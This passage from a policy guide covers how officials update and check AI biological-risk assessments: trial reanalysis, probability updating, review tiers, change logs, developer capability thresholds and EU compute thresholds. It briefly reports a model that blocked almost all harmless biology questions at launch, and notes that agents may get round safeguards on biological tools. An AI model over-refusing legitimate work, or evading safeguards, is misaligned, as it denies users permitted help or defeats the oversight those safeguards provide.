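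| Laboratory pilot | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Months, for a three-day task | Time of ten participants and specialist staff |
| Large laboratory trial | Hong and colleagues | More than a year, including eight weeks in the laboratory | $1.9 million |

Authors should check that their test set-up works before they trust a rerun. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta's staff ran common public tests on the three open models they used for comparison, to check that nothing in their system was lowering scores. They also found that Code World Model, the model they were assessing, scored best on written biology and chemistry questions when they left out the standing instructions it used elsewhere. Open models are useful for this kind of check because no developer can withdraw them, so an institute can run the same one at every update.

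### Deciding whether an older trial still applies

Authors can't repeat a laboratory trial for every new model, but they can find out how many people in the earlier trial failed because of bad advice, which a better model might correct.

Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed one task in the 2025 trial. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the hands-on work. They read the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%) instead of 12 out of 56 (21%).

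Choosing the materials required no laboratory skill, and newer models give better advice, even to badly worded questions. An update should therefore stop citing the 2025 result as evidence that current models fail at that step. The evidence on practical skill is stronger, since only 41% of the people who chose correctly went on to succeed. That rate may be too high for beginners in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

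This kind of analysis needs no new participants, but it requires chat logs and notebooks, so research teams should keep them. It also takes time. Rodriguez and colleagues published theirs almost nine months after the trial's results came out.

Better advice is only one reason an old trial may no longer apply. Hong and colleagues warned that their results might not be a good estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with extra tools built around the models. The participants used ordinary chatbots, so the results also provide little evidence about the combination of agents and biological tools that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

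Authors can use an old trial without trusting it fully by giving it less weight. In the 2025 trial, 4 of 77 people with models completed the core tasks, and the 95% interval for the success rate runs up to about 13%. If authors give each of those people a quarter of the weight when judging a new model, the evidence is equivalent to about one success among 19 people. The interval then runs up to about 26%, so authors can no longer rule out that one beginner in four would succeed. Nobody can measure the right weight, so authors should show how the conclusion changes with several different weights.

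### What a new test score can justify

Suppose the authors put the probability that a new model gives beginners material help at 20%. They then run a biology test and get a high score. They judge that such a score is three times as likely if the model gives material help as if it doesn't, for example 60% against 20%. The new probability is:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

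The probability that the model gives material help has more than doubled but is still below one half. Assessors cannot claim that the model gives such help, but it would be misleading to keep calling it unlikely. The result may justify a new trial and a statement that the question is open. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend keeping early warning signs separate from confirmed findings.

The starting probability matters a great deal, as the table shows.

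| Starting probability | After one result three times likelier if the model helps | After another independent result of the same strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |

The last column applies only if the test results are independent. Authors usually have several test scores, but METR notes that many benchmark scores seem to be highly correlated. If a second test measures much the same ability as the first, a high score on it adds very little evidence, and the probability stays near 43%.

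The factor of three is also a judgement. Results so far suggest that such factors should be modest, since the models of 2025 beat specialists on written tests but made no clear difference to beginners' overall success in the laboratory. One safeguard is to ask several people for estimates and publish the range. When the Forecasting Research Institute told forecasters the results of the laboratory trial and showed them each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk moved much closer together. Agreement doesn't make the estimates right, but it leaves fewer differences to resolve in the next trial.

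A good trial could reduce uncertainty much more than another benchmark. Suppose it has an 80% chance of detecting material help if the help is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the prior probability of material help is 43%, a positive result would raise it to 92% and a negative one would lower it to 14%. If the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting real help, the same chance Hong and colleagues had of detecting a doubling of the odds, a negative result would lower the probability only to 34%. An underpowered trial could therefore cost nearly $2 million and leave officials almost as uncertain as before.

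### Commissioning a new trial

The 2025 trial shows how such a study can be organised. Active Site ran it, and the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, funded it with support from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum had an interest in the result because some of its members had developed the models in the trial. It said in its *Latest from the FMF* that an independent advisory board would decide whether and when to release the findings. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design. However, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board that authorised publication, which had ten members according to Active Site. A government that commissioned its own trial could keep funders off the board.

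The size of the trial depends on the smallest effect that would matter to policy. The estimates below assume that 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, as in 2025, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success rate with the model | People needed in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% (double) | About 320 | About 640 |
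| 21.6% (15 points higher) | About 80 | About 160 |

A repeat of the trial at its 2025 size would therefore be nearly large enough to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, METR's example of a larger uplift, but far too small to detect a doubling reliably. The larger trial would cost about $8 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of people, but probably less, because METR says most of the costs are fixed. Researchers can also make differences easier to detect by choosing tasks that about half of beginners complete, although success at one easier task is weaker evidence about the whole process. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies so that researchers don't misjudge the difficulty again.

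Time is a bigger problem than money. If a new trial took 12 months from planning to publication, a developer releasing a model every ten weeks would release about five in that time. Four frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39 days of sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the results are mostly about the older models.

METR proposes running trials about every six months, separately from product launches, and using quick tests for the models released in between. For critical periods, it suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. Researchers would also have to keep recruiting for the internet group, or a change in who was recruited could look like a change in the models. METR thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such trials, so governments would do better to fund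 a permanent team than to assemble a new one each time.

Waiting for a trial is reasonable only if a bad decision can be reversed. A company can tighten the filters on its own service after a worrying result, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. METR advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. An update that puts the probability of material help at 43% could therefore recommend preparing safeguards now, without claiming that the danger is established.

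### How much review an update needs

Outside reviewers catch mistakes, but officials keep using the old version while they wait for the review. Elliott and colleagues and Garner and colleagues both match the review to the size of the change. If a new search finds nothing, the authors can update the search date without peer review. If new studies don't change the conclusions, a check by an editor may be enough. If the conclusions change, the update needs proper peer review, which Elliott and colleagues say should be rapid but still robust. An institute could adapt these rules for AI as follows, although the time limits are only suggestions.

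| Change | Review | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| New search date, no relevant evidence | One colleague checks the search | 2 days |
| New test scores, same conclusions | An editor and one testing specialist, plus a security check | 1 week |
| A main conclusion changes | Outside experts in AI testing, biology and policy, plus a full security review | 2 to 4 weeks |

A rough calculation shows when the longest review is worth the wait. In the earlier example of a sudden jump in capability, relying on a wrong conclusion caused 4 units of harm a month, so waiting two weeks for a review adds 2 units of harm. Suppose that without a review, a serious mistake in the update would cause the same monthly harm for six months before anyone corrected it, for a total of 24 units. The review is then worthwhile if its chance of catching such a mistake is more than 2 in 24, or about 8%. The chance is probably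 higher than that for an update written in a hurry about a contested subject.

Authors can also warn readers before the review is finished by adding a note to the current edition. They can write that a new model has met one of the assessment's failure conditions and give a date by which the revised conclusion will appear. The note makes no new claim about risk, so it needs little review and can be published within a day or two.

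### Checking for dangerous information

Even a short update on biological or chemical risk needs a security check, because attackers could learn from a new test result which model would help them most and what it would help with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information about such tests by who should see it. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the type of participant, the main findings and the study's limitations. Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and detailed analysis go only to trusted networks. For some items, the tier depends on the results.

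Withholding the names of the models tested may sometimes be right, for example if a model with weak safeguards turns out to be unusually helpful. But without the names, readers cannot tell when the finding has gone out of date. A paper could instead give the period in which the models came out, and its authors could ask a government institute to confirm the rest.

Researchers can also design studies to reduce the danger. Scale AI says it ran its study of novices entirely on computers, partly to limit potential harm, because anyone misusing the findings would still have to apply them in physical work.

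If security reviewers decide that a published paragraph was too detailed, a change log entry describing its removal will lead attackers to the old copy. Garner and colleagues advise publishers to keep all earlier versions publicly accessible, but authors should make an exception for weapons risks. They can replace the old file with a redacted one, state only that they removed material for security reasons, and leave the original with a trusted body that can confirm what changed.

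### Version numbers, change logs and notices

Readers need to know which version they have and how it differs from the one they read before. A simple two-part version number is enough. The authors raise the first number when a main conclusion changes (from 2.3 to 3.0) and the second when they add evidence or make corrections that leave the conclusions unchanged (from 2.3 to 2.4). Each version should stay fixed after publication, so that an official who cites version 2.3 can still find the same text a year later. Elliott and colleagues recommend that citations of a living review include the version number or date, and the date the reader consulted it.

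A change log should report what changed, why, and what the authors checked but left alone. An entry in an invented assessment might read:

- **Version 3.0, 12 March 2027.** Test results cover models released by 1 March 2027. The newest laboratory trial still covers models from 2025.
- **Changed:** Conclusion 3 was "Current models are unlikely to give beginners material help in the laboratory." It is now "Whether current models give beginners material help is an open question."
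- **Reason:** A new model scored much higher on two biology tests, and its advice avoids errors that misled participants in 2025.
- **Checked and unchanged:** Conclusions 1, 2 and 4.

The old edition needs a notice on its first page, because many readers will reach it through a saved link or a search engine. A notice such as "Version 3.0 replaced this edition on 12 March 2027. Conclusion 3, on help for beginners, has changed" is more useful than "A newer version is available", because officials can use it to check whether the change affects a decision they have already made.

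Medical bodies often fail to explain changes to their guidelines properly. *Updated clinical guidelines experience major reporting limitations* used a reporting checklist called CheckUp to assess guidelines that professional societies updated in 2015, and found serious gaps in reporting. AI institutes could avoid such gaps by requiring a completed change log before they publish an update.

### Common mistakes in updates

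An average over many models can hide the most dangerous one. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) avoids this by listing the exact version of each of the 18 models tested, with separate scores and a cut-off date of 10 July 2025. On a set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 77.8%, but the average for all 18 was 57%. If the next edition added several small models, the average could fall even while the best score rose. Phrases such as "AI models scored 57%" are a warning sign, as is a single trend reported across editions that tested different models.

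A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 94% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish a score of 93% from one of 96%. Readers may take a flat line near the top of a chart to mean that progress has stopped, when it may mean only that the test can no longer measure improvement. Passing a saturated test is also poor evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% probability that a model gives material help. If 95% of models that give such help would pass, and 90% of those that don't, a pass raises that probability only to 21%.

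The remedy is a harder test, but a new test has no earlier scores to compare with. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra included several tests that Turner had not seen before, one of them based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Unpublished results are a good choice because a model can't have memorised them. But one score does not show a trend, so authors should run the previous model on the new test too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* does this for a new set of 100 tasks, comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

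An update can mistake better elicitation for a better model. Suppose the old edition reported a score of 50% and the new one reports 65%, but the testers have also added tools and allowed more reasoning time. If the old model scores 60% under the new settings, 10 of the 15 points came from the settings and 5 from the new model. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, turning on reasoning mode raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 30% to 60%. Reilly and colleagues found that agents often knew enough to choose the right experiment once they received a one-sentence hint. Readers should be suspicious of a reported gain when the settings differ between editions or the update omits them. The points that came from the settings are still relevant to risk, because attackers can improve their settings too, but they mean that the old edition underestimated the old model.

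Authors sometimes correct a web page without changing its date or version number, so two officials can quote different sentences from what appears to be the same document. Readers usually discover the change when a quotation no longer matches the page, or when someone compares the page with a saved copy. Even small corrections deserve a dated notice. The *BMJ* published one seven weeks after publishing *When and how to update systematic reviews* (2016), because one author's name had been in the wrong place in the author list.

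## Checking whether a published assessment can still be used

An official briefing a minister in December 2026 may have nothing newer than a report published in February. Many of its findings will still hold, but presenting all of them as current would mislead the minister. The official can sort them by running six checks and giving each claim one of four verdicts. Each claim needs its own verdict because claims in the same report go out of date at different speeds.

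Downloading the report again is a useful first step, because authors change documents after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, and the company corrected it the next day, partly because an outside group had revised its own findings. OpenAI added material to its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 22 and 29 September.

### Six checks, in order

1. **Coverage date.** Find the last day whose evidence the authors claim to cover, and count the report's age from then. If they give only a publication date, assume that the evidence is at least a few months older.
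2. **Models tested.** Find out which models the evidence for each claim concerns. These may be much older than the coverage date.
3. **Successors since.** List the newer models from every major developer. A successor doesn't overturn a claim, but it means that someone has to check whether the claim still holds.
4. **Capability thresholds crossed since.** Look in developers' system cards and risk reports for new decisions about dangerous capabilities. Check whether the developer has reworded the threshold as well.
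5. **Safeguards and open models.** Find out whether companies have tightened or loosened their filters, and whether anyone can now download a model as capable as the ones in the report.
6. **Failure conditions.** See whether any event that the authors said would undermine their conclusions has happened. If they listed none, look for evidence they described as missing and find out whether it has since appeared.

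The first two checks require only the report itself and are enough for some claims. A statement about what one model scored in 2025, for example, needs no further checking unless someone has found a mistake in it. The third check is much easier when authors say which models they mean, as METR did when it limited its review of Anthropic's February risk report to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

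### Four verdicts

| Verdict | When to give it | How to use the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Use as it stands | The claim is about a past event, or later evidence still supports it | Quote it with its date |
| Use with stated corrections | The main point holds, but something important has changed | Quote it and put the correction beside it |
| Use as history only | It was true of the models tested but does not describe current ones | Quote it in the past tense, and never as a reason for a current decision |
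| Withdraw | It was wrong when the authors published it, or they have retracted it | Stop using it, and tell anyone who relied on it |

Sometimes a claim should be withdrawn even though no new model has come out. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk rating of "very low" without considering the platforms its contractors used, where its bioweapon filters were off. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now says that the risk in February was "low". The original rating was therefore wrong when it was published, and an official who quoted it in a briefing should correct that briefing.

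If a check produces no answer, for instance because a developer has not published its test results, the official should write "not established" next to the claim, because something may have changed without the developer reporting it.

### Running the checks on the 2026 international report

Section 2.1.4 of the second *International AI Safety Report*, on biological and chemical risks, uses evidence published before December 2025, so by December 2026 all of it was at least a year old. The section relies mainly on evidence about o3, Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which came out between April and August 2025. All three developers of these models have released several generations since then.

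The section does not list failure conditions, but it does mention missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues wrote that a trial funded by the Frontier Model Forum had not yet reported results. That laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, came out in the same month as the report.

The fourth check takes the most work. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain known weapons and use them to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of weapons, if it can take the place of rare specialists.

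| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer's judgement on biological and chemical risk |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Probably reaches CB-1; catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" |
| April | GPT-5.5 | About the same level as Mythos Preview |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Treated as reaching CB-1; below CB-2, but a "much less clear judgment" than before |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as reaching CB-1; below CB-2 |
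| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Reaches CB-1; below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Below CB-2 |

Teran compared the two April models. The judgements from June to September come from Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and discusses the November card. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

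The biggest change concerns CB-1. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. By September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. This judgement concerns the model's ability without the safeguards on the public version. It comes from Anthropic's own assessment, since the published laboratory trials cover only models from 2025.

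### Why "below the threshold" can mislead

Anthropic has not said that any model reaches CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, but the wording of that threshold has changed. It once covered AI that could "significantly help" well-resourced threat actors. The Next Web reports that under the wording in the August risk report, a model has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company wrote that its models might provide significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, so an official should not treat "not crossed" in August as the same finding as "not crossed" in February.

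The evidence behind the November decision is also hard to interpret. Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, Mythos 5.2 made the work about 7.5 times as fast. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

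Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have put it above. He also doubted that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the September decision, points out that most of the evidence depends on tests that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

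Other developers' ratings need the same care. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is not evidence about biology. According to Google DeepMind, Google changed its framework on 17 April 2026, adding "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. Google's 2025 warning about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came from an older version of the framework, so it does not show how Google rates Gemini 4. Unless an official has found the companies' own biological ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the entry for both should be "not established".

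### Verdicts on the main claims

| Claim in section 2.1.4 | What has happened since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI models can give detailed information relevant to making weapons | Developers now rate their models as more capable | Use as it stands |
| o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting | Newer models have come out, but the result for o3 is the same | Use as it stands |
| Developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons | Anthropic now judges that its models can help people with basic training | History only |
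| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the frameworks described | Anthropic has reworded a threshold and Google has added new levels | History only |
| One study found substantial help with stand-in tasks, but larger studies are needed | Two trials from February 2026 gave different results | Use with corrections |
| Experts disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or trained people | Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could help well-resourced groups | Use with corrections |
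| There is little research on how much AI agents make biological tools easier to use | In early tests, agents could choose and operate some tools | Use with corrections |
| Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had safeguards | Agents may be able to get round the safeguards that exist | Use with corrections |
| Safeguards on general-purpose models have improved but are imperfect | Filters have changed several times, and open models are stronger | Use with corrections |
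| Screening orders for synthetic DNA can reduce the risk | US senators have proposed making it compulsory | Use with corrections |
| It is unclear how much equipment and materials hold attackers back | No published trial has tested this | Use as it stands |

None of these claims has turned out to be wrong at the time of publication, so none needs withdrawing.

The claim about novices is the one an official is most likely to quote, and it now understates what developers believe. A corrected version for a briefing might read:

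In 2025, AI companies could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that its latest model could help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon if its safeguards did not stop them. Published laboratory trials cover only models from 2025.

The correction on uplift studies should mention both February trials, because novices with AI did much better on computer-based problems but no better on the core laboratory tasks.

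The debate about who benefits most from AI also needs updating, because officials used to hear mainly about beginners, whereas CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This shows that capable users with hostile aims exist, but not that they have benefited from AI. The cases in Anthropic's September misuse report do not settle that question either.

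The official has to check each company's current safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. By 7 August it had cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring risky areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic made the change to stop blocking harmless questions, so it is not evidence that the model is less dangerous than the company first thought. Teran notes that SecureBio was unsure how well GPT-5.5's safeguards would withstand attempts to get round them.

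Company filters also protect against less than they did, now that anyone can download Kimi K3. Bengio and colleagues note that people can remove safeguards from models they download. The corrected assessment should state that models with GPT-5's general ability are available without a company's filters, and that it is not established whether these models help with weapons.

Safeguards on specialised tools have a similar weakness, so in July the Frontier Model Forum recommended combining them with controls on the AI agents and on access to synthetic DNA. In February, US Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would make DNA suppliers screen orders and check who their customers are. Analysts cited by Teran warn that comparing orders with known dangerous sequences could miss new ones designed by AI. The Forum reports that improved screening tools can detect some altered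 sequences but will need continual updating.

### Precaution or waiting

After these checks, an official may know that an old finding no longer applies but have nothing to replace it with, and someone still has to decide whether to act.

Old assessments tend to understate what models can do, and the case for precaution is strongest when the possible harm is severe and permanent. In the EU's Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* invokes the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data, and calls for companies to consider current trends when identifying them. OpenAI applied the same reasoning when it added safeguards to ChatGPT Agent, as *ChatGPT agent* explains, and again when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities.

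Restrictions, however, have drawbacks that begin immediately. The knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and drugs, and Teran's interviews suggest that safeguards often hinder legitimate research. Early alarms can also be wrong, as the 2023 exercise without a control group showed. A law based on outdated evidence may restrict the wrong thing for years.

A measure that is easy to reverse avoids much of this conflict. Suppose a restriction costs 1 unit a month in lost research. If current models give attackers material help, the restriction prevents 4 units of harm a month, and otherwise it prevents none. A trial will settle the question in 12 months, and the government is planning for the next five years. It has three options:

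- **Wait.** Do nothing for a year, then restrict only if the trial shows material help.
- **Restrict temporarily.** Act now, then lift the restriction if the trial shows no material help.
- **Restrict permanently.** Act now and keep the restriction for all five years.

Let p be the probability that the models give material help. Waiting and the temporary restriction differ only in the first year, when the restriction costs 12 units and prevents 48p units of harm on average. It is therefore better than waiting if:

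48p > 12, or p > 25%

The permanent restriction costs 60 units over five years and prevents 240p. Waiting has a net benefit of 3 units a month for the last 48 months if the models do give material help, or 144p on average. The permanent restriction is better than waiting only if:

240p − 60 > 144p, or p > 62.5%

The government should impose a temporary restriction, not a permanent one, at the 43% probability in the earlier example of a high test score. The numbers are invented, and a real trial might give the wrong answer, but a reversible measure can generally be justified on weaker evidence than a permanent one.

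The biology filters on Fable 5 are an example of a reversible measure. Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology at launch and relaxed the filters about two months later. Governments usually move more slowly, and a temporary rule can stay in force because nobody gets round to removing it. An expiry date helps, and so does stating in advance what evidence would justify an extension.

A government's decision to wait is sometimes irreversible, because nobody can recall an open model if the developer releases it in the meantime. If the government instead asks the developer to delay the release for three months, it can still change its mind later.

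### Test results without agreed limits

The calculation above has an answer only because it puts a value on the harm, but governments rarely say how much risk they would accept. Several experts told Teran that this was an urgent problem. They said the field had focused on producing test results without first agreeing on risk tolerances or "red lines", so officials could not turn the results into policy.

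Forecasts have the same problem. In the survey described earlier, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. That is an increase from at least 300 expected deaths a year to at least 1,500. Ministers, rather than biologists, have to decide whether this justifies stricter controls, because the answer depends on how much risk the public will accept and what the controls would cost.

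Agreeing on limits in advance is difficult because people disagree about what is tolerable, and a limit tied to one test may become useless once models reach its maximum score. According to *Section 2*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic has since February put less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on its own overall judgement of the risk. That gives the company more room to consider new evidence, but makes its decisions harder for outsiders to predict or challenge.

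*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the top thresholds as red lines and adding earlier warning levels based on how far a model removes particular obstacles. It points out that Anthropic had already introduced protections against new kinds of weapons when it judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2. Warning levels would make such decisions easier to explain. A government could do the same, for example by deciding that a 25% probability of material help justifies temporary restrictions and that a higher probability justifies a law.

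### Legal thresholds also go out of date

Even when a government sets a limit, the limit can become outdated. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Lawmakers chose computing power because it is a rough guide to a model's capabilities and a company can measure it before testing.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models. When the Commission published the final text in July 2025, they warned in an accompanying statement that this threshold might soon stop singling out those models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Their examples of the most advanced models were o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have several successors.

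A fixed threshold can go wrong in two ways. Suppose that the computing power used for the largest models triples every year, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third. After two years, the largest models use nine times as much computing power as before, and many ordinary models are over the threshold. Meanwhile, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations now takes only:

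10²⁵ ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

A new model with that ability would be well below the threshold, so the law would not presume that it posed a systemic risk. Raising the threshold would exclude some of the ordinary models, but it would also exclude more of the efficient ones.

The drafters suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, give companies a quick way to show that a model above it does not pose systemic risk, or consider thresholds based on capabilities. It could also announce that it will enforce the rules only for risks specific to the most advanced models. A capability threshold would address efficient models best, but it would depend on tests that also go out of date.

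The drafters also recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. Predictable rules help companies plan, but a developer that releases a model every ten weeks would release about ten in two years. The drafters proposed a foresight unit in the EU's AI Office to notice changes sooner, because watching the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job".

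A legal threshold remains binding until lawmakers or regulators change it, so an official can't set it aside like an old report. But they can treat it as a rule about which companies have duties, and look elsewhere for evidence of which models are dangerous.
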